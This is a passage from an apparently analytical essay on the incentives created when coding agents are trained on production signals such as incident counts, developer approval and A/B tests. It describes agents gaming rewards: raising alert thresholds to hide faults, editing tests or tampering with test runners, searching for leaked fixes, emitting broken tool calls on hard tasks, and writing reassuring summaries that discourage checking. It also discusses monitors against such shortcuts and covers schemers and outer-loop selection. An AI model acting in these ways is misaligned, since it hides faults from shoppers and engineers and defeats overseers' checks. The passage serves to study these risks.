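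By the formal definition, the agent has a control incentive over the threshold but not over the code, even though the diagram has a path through the code. Every policy with the highest reward raises the threshold. If the threshold went back to its old value while the rest of the agent's decision stayed the same, the reward would drop from 0 to −5, or to −1 if the agent had also repaired the code. But one of these policies only raises the threshold, and under that policy no change to the code affects the reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to fix the bug, although the reward was meant to make the checkout more reliable.

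This difference could affect training quickly. Suppose the agent attempts the task eight times, seven attempts repair the code and one raises the threshold, and exactly one incident is recorded after each repair. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. With the group scoring used in *LEGO-RL*, the raised threshold gets about +2.6 and each repair gets about −0.4, so training would make all seven repairs less likely.

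The old test suite gives all eight attempts a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Passing attempts also tie in larger groups that include failures. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* that pass-or-fail rewards give every passing attempt in a group the same score. A suite that passes both changes gives the same reward for silencing the alert as for the repair, so a model that already tended to silence alerts would keep doing so. A test that simulates a slow payment provider and counts the charges would break the tie in favour of the repair.

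Finding faults in some other way can restore the incident reward's incentive to repair the code much more easily than it can remove the incentive to silence the alert. Suppose customer support notices each hidden fault with probability $q$ and opens an incident for it. Raising the threshold alone then earns $-5q$ on average, while repairing the code alone earns −1, so repairing scores higher once $q$ is above 20%. But doing both earns $-q$ on average, which is better than −1 unless support notices every fault.

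Engineers also raise alert thresholds for good reasons, such as to silence an alert that wakes somebody every night over nothing. The incident count doesn't distinguish this from hiding a fault. The agent could lower the count in other ways, but in this example a single setting is enough to reverse the ranking of the two changes.

### Present, revealed and pursued

An agent may never act on an incentive its reward creates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if training would teach the behaviour at better than chance levels, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

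A recommender system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, because losing them would improve its score. This incentive may stay hidden if the training method doesn't connect a recommendation to its later effect on who uses the site. Even if training reveals the incentive, the system may not act on it, because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard or because other ways of raising the score work better.

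At the checkout, there is an incentive to raise the alert threshold because fewer alerts mean fewer recorded incidents. That incentive could stay hidden if training scored each change only on incidents in the first hour, while the faults appeared on busy Saturdays. The higher threshold would still improve the agent's later scores, but the change that caused the improvement would get no credit for it. Comparing whole models on a month of incidents could connect the two. In some of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, an outer loop of this sort revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

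Suppose now that the attribution window covers the whole month, so the incentive is revealed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries. If one attempt in a thousand raises the threshold, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including one that does. With one group per task, a thousand tasks would produce about eight such groups. Random variation in incidents also makes it harder to distinguish raising the threshold from an ordinary repair. If incidents after a repair follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, 37% of repairs also record no incidents and look as good as a raised threshold. Training might need many examples to find the difference, and if the run ended before then, the agent would not pursue the incentive even though it was revealed.

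If an agent leaves the alerts alone, that is weak evidence that its reward is sound. Krueger and colleagues note that when a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, researchers often can't tell whether the training method hid the incentive or the learner lacked skill, data or luck. If the agent never discovered that interfering with alerts could raise its reward, a more capable model trained on the same reward might.

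### What tests leave out

Tests have a serious weakness too, because they check only part of what developers want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. That noise was considerable, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI patches had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

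The agents METR tested couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers can, and the newest dates from autumn 2025, so today's agents may do better. The study still shows how much an automated grader that tests a few behaviours can miss compared with a maintainer who considers the whole project.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Qwen found a task whose entire instruction was "do-while loop", but whose tests also required bitwise operators. This error seems less common on carefully screened tasks. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

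Qwen judges a reward by three properties. *Scalability* means a developer can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the signal captures. *Robustness* is whether the signal stays faithful as the model trained to maximize it gets stronger. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only a small part of the user's intent. A language model acting as judge is scalable and more faithful but easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

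Production signals are attractive because they could be more faithful than unit tests. An incident count, for example, can register faults that no test author thought of. Qwen acknowledges that a repair of the root cause and a workaround that only suppresses the symptoms can both pass the same tests. But a production signal can still be a worse proxy than a good test. At the checkout, the incident count ranked the workaround above the repair. To favour the repair, the shop would need to measure the double charges themselves, perhaps by comparing its orders with the payment provider's records.

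Some of the missing faithfulness is available without production. Dong and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, have a second model inspect all the attempts at a task side by side. It can read the code and run its own checks before it ranks the attempts that passed. The criteria include unintended side effects and whether the patch changes more than it needs to. Each passing attempt $i$ then gets a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its score becomes

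$$A_i^{\star} = (1-\bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them. If four of eight attempts pass, each would normally score 0.5. With factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the better two score 0.67 and the others 0.33, and the total stays the same. In a comparison on coding tasks alone, this method improved the pass rate on a benchmark of long software tasks in the later part of training. The agents also needed fewer turns.

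Such a grader might well detect that an agent had raised an alert threshold when the task was to stop double charges. But the factor is always above zero, so a poor attempt that passes still gets a positive, though smaller, score. The grader is also another proxy, which a stronger agent might learn to exploit.

Developers could also train agents on operational work in a sandbox. *SREGym* (2026) presents a benchmark of simulated production failures for agents that keep services running, and there are plans to adapt it for reinforcement learning. The reward would not depend on what any shopper or engineer does. Because the simulation creates the fault, the reward could be based on whether the fault is gone, regardless of what the alerts show.

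### Cheating under test rewards

Agents can learn to cheat without production signals. Qwen reviewed its agents' attempts at sandbox tasks and found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. In 30% of attempts, the agent shaped its code around the tests it could read. In 21% it searched the repository's history for traces of the fix, in 8% it interfered with the system that runs the tests, and in 4% it changed the tests or their expected results. Some agents also reasoned about the grader. While considering whether to restore a test file, one wondered whether the grader would run its own version instead.

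Qwen had already removed later commits from the repositories and closed other obvious leaks. Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower chance of passing. The main exception was finding the solution, for instance by downloading the original pull request. The agent did this in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

Qwen then added a monitor to the training that checked the full record of each attempt, including commands, network requests and edits, and penalised attempts that matched a known shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

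These figures are imperfect because the monitor that penalises the shortcuts also counts them, so any it misses count as clean work. The improvement is still large, and without the monitor the test score could stay high while clean performance collapsed late in training. Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on many synthetic tasks with test-based rewards.

A similar monitor could work in production for anything the agent does directly. An edit to an alert threshold appears in the agent's record just as an edit to a test does. But the record doesn't cover what other people do afterward. It contains the summary the agent wrote, but doesn't show whether that summary led an engineer to overlook a fault.

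### Learning from developers' replies

Qwen's study of developer feedback is the best evidence in its report that signals from real use can improve a coding agent. The study used the 125,528 engineer sessions that Qwen had labelled for approval and rejection. Of the rejections, 57% were for errors in carrying out the work and 21% were for misunderstanding the request.

Qwen compared three ways of training on these sessions. Plain imitation taught the model to reproduce everything the assistant had done. A weighted version gave approved work slightly more influence and rejected work slightly less. The span-level method divided each session into spans, where a span $S$ is the assistant's whole response to one request, and gave each span the value

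$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here, $y_t$ is one token of the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training. Both probabilities depend on the conversation up to that token. The value is positive if the model has become more likely to produce the span. Training raises the value for approved spans, lowers it for rejected ones, and uses imitation for the rest.

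On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, the model solved 14.8% of tasks after plain imitation and 28.1% after the span-level method. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 54.2% and 59.8%. All the methods used the same sessions, so the gain came from using the developers' verdicts. Discarding the rejected work produced a worse model than plain imitation did. Failed attempts still contain a lot of ordinary, competent coding, and the span-level method could learn from the failures directly.

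The developers had written all their replies before training began, so the new model could not change them. The diagram for this training therefore has no path from the model's actions through a developer to the reward. The study shows that developers' reactions contain useful information about quality, but it does not test what a model learns when it can influence the next reaction. The model could still learn bad habits, since a confident summary that won approval for unfinished work would count as a good example. But it couldn't try even more confident summaries and get rewarded for them.

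Qwen leaves learning from live feedback to future work, but Cursor has already done it. Jackson and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want to get something done and complain when they don't. Each attempt to cheat, they argue, therefore becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

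That argument works when the person who supplies the reward can see the harm. A developer whose agent leaves a task unfinished will often notice the same afternoon. In the checkout case, the raised threshold harms shoppers, but their double charges affect the reward only if somebody opens an incident. The engineers see no problem on the dashboard, just as they would after a successful repair.

### A difference in degree, and one in kind

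In many respects, production rewards only extend what tests already do. A passing test is also an outcome, and an agent trained on tests can gain by predicting how the grader works. Editing a test is much like raising an alert threshold, because each leaves the fault in place and changes how it is measured. The remedies are similar too. A developer can restore the original tests before grading, and a company could identify incidents from raw error logs, using thresholds that the agent can't edit.

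Live attempts are also harder to compare. Eight attempts at a sandbox task start from identical copies, but attempts on a live checkout service would all change the same system and so affect one another.

Replacing unit tests with production signals changes the agent's incentives in kind, because the reward then depends partly on people. With a purely test-based reward, training doesn't reward the agent for changing an engineer's mind, however capable the agent becomes. Once her judgement affects the reward, an agent that gets better at persuasion may also score better. Developers can't restore her opinion to what it was before she read the agent's summary, and they have no correct version of her judgement to grade against.

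## How far ahead would such training teach an agent to look?

An agent that wins an engineer's trust might benefit the same afternoon or a year later. Training can strengthen this behaviour only if the benefit arrives within the period when outcomes are measured, and only if it is credited to the actions that produced it. The same limit applies to good effects, so an agent whose rewards all arrive within an hour would not be rewarded for writing code that is still easy to change months later.

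### Which later effects earn credit

Suppose the checkout agent adds its retry rule on Monday. The engineer approves it within minutes, and on Saturday it floods the payment service. A common way to write the credit for an action taken on day $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{W} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ days later, $W$ is the attribution window in days, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the window closes on Monday evening, the flood doesn't count, and the rule scores as well as a safe one. With a two-week window and a discount factor of 0.9, the flood counts at 59% of its weight. Setting $\gamma$ to zero leaves only the immediate reward, and researchers call a learner trained that way *myopic*.

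The episode boundary determines which actions get credit for the results counted within the window. Suppose the engineer returns on Thursday with another request and approves that day's work after a glance, because the agent's confident summary on Monday impressed her. If each session is a separate episode, her approval reinforces only what the agent did on Thursday. If the company joined the two sessions into one episode, her approval would also reinforce Monday's summary.

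Both limits are short for Cursor's Composer, which usually gets feedback within an hour. If it moves to longer tasks with rarer but clearer feedback, as Jackson and colleagues expect, the window will lengthen with the task. Training could then reinforce preparation, such as writing a test early in the day that prevents a mistake in the afternoon. It could also reinforce putting the unfinished parts where the developer looks last. The window would still end when she responded, so it would not include Saturday's flood.

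Cursor is lengthening its training episodes in simulation too. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe attempts much longer than the text the model can take in at once. The agent summarises its progress and continues from the summary, so an early action can earn credit for a result hundreds of actions later. But the credit becomes less precise as attempts get longer, and according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single attempt can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

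### The incentivized episode

How far ahead training pushes a model to look doesn't depend on which stretch of work a company calls an episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might perform well in training as a way to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively penalises the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happens after training ends affects any update.

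For an agent that keeps returning to the same codebase and engineer, the intuitive episode is one session. The incentivized episode is longer if training rewards the agent for giving something up in one session to do better in a later one. For example, the agent might spend part of Monday tidying the checkout code, which annoys an engineer in a hurry but benefits the shop and makes Thursday's request easier. It might also leave a small fault on Monday so that it can please her with a quick fix on Thursday, which would help the agent's later session but not the shop.

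Carlsmith describes a simple case where an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. As he understands it, basic policy-gradient training, the kind of update most coding agents get, teaches the agent to take the single point. A gift on Monday raises Tuesday's reward, but the update after Tuesday strengthens only what the agent did on Tuesday. Live training on separate sessions would therefore probably have an incentivized episode of about one session, even if it continued for months with the same users. Carlsmith is unsure about the details for some training methods, and recommends reading the algorithm closely and running experiments.

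A company could reward distant effects without waiting for them. Suppose an experienced reviewer reads the retry rule on Monday and predicts that it will cause trouble at the weekend. If the reward reflects her prediction, training can discourage the rule five days before the flood. Carlsmith leaves this case out of his definition, which counts only consequences that have actually happened, but notes that it could train a model to optimise over long periods using short episodes. The agent would then gain by influencing the reviewer's forecast, whereas changing what happens on Saturday would help only if she foresaw it. (A method called MONA uses this separation deliberately, to keep training short-sighted.)

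The incentivized episode also doesn't limit how far ahead a model's goals may extend. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model trained to collect gold coins in ten minutes might learn to pursue as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, and training penalises the longer one only when pursuing it reduces the number of coins collected within the ten minutes. The definition uses calendar time, but a model may learn its limits in other units. A coding agent that learned to finish within 200 turns has not learned a limit in days, and if it runs only when an alert arrives, it could spread those turns over a month.

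### Rare results and noisy ones

Suppose a company did extend the window to cover incidents. It would then have to learn from events that seldom happen. A standard formula gives the number of observations needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 1.0% of deployments cause an incident and a better agent would reduce that to 0.9%, each group needs about 148,000 deployments. If developers accept 30% of suggestions and a better model would raise that to 33%, each group needs about 3,800 suggestions. Both are relative changes of 10%, but detecting the change in the rarer event takes 39 times as much data.

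A company that deploys 20 times a day would need about 40 years to fill both groups. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, so it could collect enough suggestions within a minute even if it showed one for only 1 in 30 requests.

This calculation illustrates the noise but does not model gradient training. Training takes a small step after each batch, whether or not the result is significant, and the errors partly cancel over many batches. But the formula assumes that the two groups differ in one known way, whereas training has to identify which of the hundreds of actions in an attempt made the difference.

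A longer window makes that harder because it takes in more unrelated events. If the checkout averages one incident a week unrelated to the agent, a one-hour window has about a 1 in 168 chance of containing one, while a two-week window will contain two on average.

Signals from the developer are far more plentiful, but they also have problems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from 707 public repositories whose developers had agreed to record them. In the current version, with data up to September, 59.4% of the lines that agents produced ended up in a commit. The figure is 65.4% if we exclude lines that the agent itself rewrote. Developers deleted most of the rest before committing.

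In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns. Including interruptions raises the share to 50.2%. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so this feedback comes quickly and often. By the formula above, detecting a 10% relative drop in pushback would take about 1,800 turns per group, or somewhat more because turns within a session resemble each other.

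Pushback is an imprecise measure of bad work, though, because a correction can supply information that the developer forgot to give. Qwen counted 20.0% of its own engineers' replies as negative, less than half the rate in SWE-chat. The two studies had different users, agents and definitions, and both teams used language models to apply the definitions.

The share of code that developers keep may not reflect how secure the code is. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this may reflect better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. The tasks and developers also differed, so vibe coding may not be the cause. Still,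 an agent rewarded for lines kept would have scored higher in the sessions with more flagged weaknesses, and any harm from those weaknesses might not appear for months.

These signals also shift for reasons unrelated to any one agent. In the April version of the dataset, 44.3% of the agents' lines reached a commit, about 15 percentage points fewer than in September. Between those versions, the number of sessions more than tripled and Claude Code's share of them fell from 85% to 69%. Vibe coding rose from 18.3% of sessions in February to 52.6% in early September, according to the dataset's website (SWE-chat, 2026). A company comparing this month's agent with last spring's could mistake such a change for an improvement. Comparing agents over the same weeks avoids that, but the dataset still leaves out sessions whose developers abandoned the agent's work entirely, which probably makes all the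 figures too favourable.

### When a short-sighted learner looks ahead

A short window doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, because an outer loop can reveal incentives that stay hidden in ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a learner could improve its later results by changing the data it would face. In both, the learner was meant to do as well as possible on the current round and ignore the effect on the next one.

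In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, both of which average zero. It minimises its squared error on the current round by predicting zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no randomness in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's. A far-sighted learner would make that prediction whenever the variance was greater than 0.25.

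In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The agent's discount factor was zero, so in principle it should have learned to defect.

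Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. In the dilemma, the previous move adds the same amount to the reward for either choice, so a learner comparing the two finds defecting half a point better whatever that move was. Similarly, an engineer's growing trust wouldn't, by itself, reinforce the behaviour that earned it, because the trust raises the reward for nearly anything the agent does on Thursday.

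Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. It trains many learners in parallel and, after a set number of steps called the interval, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests, which in the dilemma meant learning to cooperate.

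The outer loop compares whole learners, and a learner that cooperates with probability $p$ gets an average of

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

which rises with $p$. Within each learner, training pushes $p$ down. Between learners, copying favours a high $p$. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to act, and with larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for it to copy.

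Cooperation persisted even when the outer loop acted after every step and scored only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperating agents, each earning 0. One agent defects and earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy defects in a game where the last move was cooperation, so it also earns 0.5. The original defects again, but the last move in its game was its own defection, so it gets −0.5, the lowest reward of the five. The outer loop then replaces the original with a copy of its copy. The two defectors keep replacing each other, and the three cooperators survive.

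That example depends on a correlation between cooperating now and being in a better situation, which arises because agents that cooperate now probably cooperated before. To separate this mechanism from longer-term optimisation, Krueger and colleagues tested each alone. The first control used an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval of steps. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if longer-term optimisation was the cause.

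The second control had no outer loop. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running average of the reward for each action. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which gives −0.5. The averages can then make cooperation look about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled on cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had given the agent one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started it in the good state. Without that initialisation, it always learned to defect.

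The last experiment simulated a recommender on a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each visitor would click, and the site put that article at the top. When a user saw an article, users of that type became more interested in similar ones. Users also became more likely to return if the top article matched their interests. The network could therefore raise its accuracy by making its audience easier to predict.

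With population-based training on 20 networks, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests also drifted further and faster, and the mix of users changed sooner. In most runs, one type of user eventually made up nearly the whole audience. The outer loop increased these changes only among networks with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, it was associated with smaller changes. An incentive may have little visible effect until the learner is good enough to exploit it.

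Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so it provides no evidence of how much real recommenders change their users. It does show that an outer loop can amplify such a change without anyone altering the measure of success. The result depended on starting with a balanced audience and on the audience changing faster than individual interests did.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own relative score. In both simple tests, this brought results close to those of ordinary learners, though with ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

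In the recommender simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies diverge, and what works for one audience may not work for another. Codebases differ at least as much as those audiences did. An agent moved from one shop's checkout to another's would find different tests, conventions and colleagues, so a developer of coding agents can't count on getting the same result as in the simple tests.

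### Choosing between checkpoints as an outer loop

According to AI Engineer's write-up of Robinson's talk, Cursor's outer loop includes A/B tests between checkpoints. These tests might reveal long-range incentives, as population-based training did, since some of the necessary conditions hold for a coding product. An A/B test can last for weeks, so it can pick up effects that a one-hour window misses. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises a discussion in which Cursor's team considered such signals, including whether code "sticks around", whether users switch to another model and whether they leave the product altogether. A developer who leaves in the third week may be reacting to something the agent did in the first.

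The checkpoint must also benefit from its own earlier behaviour. It does if each developer uses the same checkpoint throughout the test, because a checkpoint that tidied her code on Monday, or talked her out of checking it, will still be working with her on Thursday. Assigning each request to a random checkpoint would spread those benefits across checkpoints, much as context swapping does. Sharing a codebase has a partly similar effect, because colleagues using the other checkpoint also benefit from the tidier code.

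Population-based training also copies the winners' weights directly. A company does the same if it trains its next model from the winning checkpoint. In Robinson's description, though, staff design training tasks based on the results, so a tendency that nobody has noticed is less likely to spread. If staff do turn a tendency into a task, it can spread much faster, because every update in the inner loop then pushes the model towards it.

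The scale of selection is much less similar. Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 learners that differed from the start, while a company typically compares a few closely related checkpoints, and does so slowly. At one release every five hours, Cursor could produce 33 checkpoints during a one-week test, so it couldn't compare most of them in such tests.

A team building engaging chatbots faced similar limits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes seven versions developed between January and July 2024, mostly selected using offline measures. The team ran small A/B tests on three of them. The estimated effect on engagement was positive in all three tests, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

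How far a few tests like these could shift a model depends on how much its checkpoints vary. Suppose checkpoints differ in how strongly their summaries discourage checking, and this trait has a correlation of 0.2 with the test result. If the variation follows a normal distribution, picking the better-scoring of two checkpoints raises the trait by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, and picking the best of eight raises it by about 0.28. Ten rounds of picking the better of two would add up to about 1.1 standard deviations if each new pair varied as much as the last. But these standard deviations measure the spread between sibling checkpoints, which may be very small.

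Carlsmith likewise expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. He says the same of researchers trying several training methods and keeping the best, which he considers too weak a form of selection to matter much when estimating the chance of scheming. Weak selection could matter more for a coding product. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary training worked against cooperation at every step, so the outer loop had to overcome that pressure. But ordinary training doesn't oppose a habit that makes no difference to the immediate reward, so even slight selection for it can accumulate over several generations of models.

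Correlation could produce a similar effect without deliberate selection. Suppose two checkpoints serve separate groups of developers for a month, and the company pools the data to train the next model. Developers who had the tidier checkpoint now have cleaner code, so sessions that include tidying also tend to get higher rewards. An update that ignores which checkpoint each session came from would attribute some of that difference to tidying. Comparing sessions only with others from the same checkpoint would remove most of the effect. Cursor's live training gives the effect little time to build up because each version lasts only a few hours.

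Many behaviours that might worry a company don't need a long horizon. A summary that discourages checking can win approval the same afternoon, and a raised alert threshold can reduce recorded incidents within the hour. Ordinary training with a short window can reinforce both. An outer loop would matter most for behaviour that lowers the agent's approval today but benefits it later, such as steering an engineer towards a design that only the agent can easily maintain.

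## Would the agent learn to plan over consequences, or only habits that score well?

A coding agent might foresee that an engineer will depend on it if only it can maintain her code, and steer her towards such a design for that reason. Or it might write convoluted code out of habit, because training strengthened the habit when engineers who couldn't maintain the code without the agent kept coming back. Both agents would earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward alone which one training produced.

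Three claims need separate evidence. The *incentive* claim is that influencing some outcome raises the reward. The *behaviour* claim is that the trained agent acts in ways that influence the outcome. The *planning* claim is that the agent predicts the effects of its actions and chooses actions for those effects, which is outcome-steering in the full sense.

Rewarding an agent for few recorded incidents at the checkout gives it an incentive to raise the alert threshold. An agent that raises thresholds whenever a task touches monitoring may only have learned a habit. It is planning if it raises them because it has worked out that fewer alerts lead to fewer recorded incidents.

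The difference matters once circumstances change. Suppose the shop stops counting alerts and starts counting customer complaints. The agent with the habit would keep raising thresholds, which would no longer help its score. The planning agent would look for whatever affects complaints, so it might fix the double charges or make the contact form harder to find. Neither action resembles anything it did before, so a reviewer with a list of its old tricks would not expect either one.

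### The steps from incentive to planning

An incentive leads to planning only if several things are true:

1. The model tries the behaviour during training.
2. Attempts that include the behaviour score higher, by enough for training to pick up the difference.
3. Choosing actions by their predicted consequences scores better than the habits training could find instead.
4. The model can already make those predictions well enough to act on them.
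5. Training strengthens the predicting and choosing in a form that carries over to new situations.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to produce the behaviour. They also give common habits a head start over rare plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under the group scoring that many coding agents train with. If the behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and those attempts have an average normalised score of $\bar{A}$, then each batch changes the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, by

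$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Scores within a group average zero. So if the behaviour beats the alternatives by $g$ standard deviations, $\bar{A}$ equals $(1-\pi)g$ and the change is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)g$.

Suppose half of an agent's summaries contain a reassuring phrase that raises the score by 0.1 standard deviations. One attempt in a thousand contains a plan to reduce incident reports, and the plan raises the score by 2 standard deviations. The phrase gains 0.025 units per batch and the plan about 0.002, so the phrase initially spreads 12 times faster, although it raises the score by only a twentieth as much. The Beam team found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning predicted its later frequency better when combined with the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

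However, planning may not be rare at the start. A coding agent asked to fix a retry rule already has to predict what the rule will do when the payment provider slows down. To plan how its changes will affect the number of incidents, it would have to extend that reasoning a few steps, to the alert, the on-call engineer and the incident record.

### Predicting a developer and changing her

Cursor's Tab model has the simplest production reward to work through. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0, so the expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

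This reward favours a model that can distinguish situations where developers are more likely to accept a suggestion from those where they are less likely to. Suppose developers would accept 10% of suggestions in half of all situations and 50% in the other half. Always showing a suggestion gives an average reward of 0.05, and never showing one gives zero. Showing suggestions only in the better half gives an average of 0.125. Training therefore pushes Tab towards some internal estimate of what the developer will do, though that estimate could still be shallow.

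An agent can predict how a developer will respond to a suggestion while treating her habits as fixed. To plan to change those habits, it must also predict how today's suggestion will affect them, and its reward must include the benefit of the change. Suppose Tab shows a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance, for an average reward of −0.05, and seeing it raises the developer's chance of accepting each of the next ten suggestions by two percentage points. This adds 0.20 to the total expected reward from those ten, which outweighs the loss on the first. But if training scores each suggestion only on the developer's response to it, the first still gets −0.05 on average, so training discourages showing it.

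Tab's actual reward loosens this limit slightly, because it also counts the chance to jump to other places in the code and show more suggestions there. A coding agent is less limited than Tab because it writes explanations, asks questions and makes edits before the developer reacts. An early message that changes her opinion can therefore earn credit within the same episode.

### Varied codebases and uniform rewards

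Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a trained model as a bundle of *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations that influence its actions, and ask which of these cause behaviour that training rewards. A pattern can be very narrow, such as one that closes every bracket it opens, or general, such as one that favours whatever action the model predicts will earn high reward. They call a model dominated by this second pattern a *reward-seeker*.

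In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent that aims only to pass the correct tests doesn't earn the maximum, because it could get more reward by also passing the erroneous tests and scoring higher with the reward model. Three kinds of agent could earn the maximum: a reward-seeker; a *schemer*, which pursues some other long-term goal and seeks a high score because that helps it get deployed; and a *kludge*, a mixture of narrower drives and habits that happen to cover everything the reward measures.

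Varied training makes a kludge of narrow habits less likely. When the model has no suitable habit for an environment but can work out what would score well, training strengthens that reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns rather than memorising texts. Monitoring systems vary widely between companies, so an agent that had learned to edit one alert file would usually fail elsewhere. Suppose this habit succeeds in 5% of codebases, while investigating how the company opens incidents succeeds in 60%. If success is worth one point and investigating carries a 0.1-point penalty, the habit scores 0.05 on average and investigating scores 0.5.

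They also give a reason to expect the opposite. If a developer uses only a handful of kinds of reward, one drive for each could be enough. A production reward might well be a single formula applied to every customer, however much their codebases differ. Some ways of raising it would also be much the same everywhere. A confident summary can win approval in any codebase, so an agent could become very good at reassuring engineers without predicting how they will react. Training should therefore push the agent towards planning more strongly when it has to influence infrastructure than when it only has to influence a reader.

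Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer model learned from production rewards to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and to ask questions instead of making risky edits. This is direct evidence that the model learned behaviour from those rewards, but not that it learned to plan. They write that it "figured out" how to use broken calls this way, but they publish none of its reasoning, and a learned association between difficult-looking tasks and broken calls would produce the same result.

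### Does reward become a goal?

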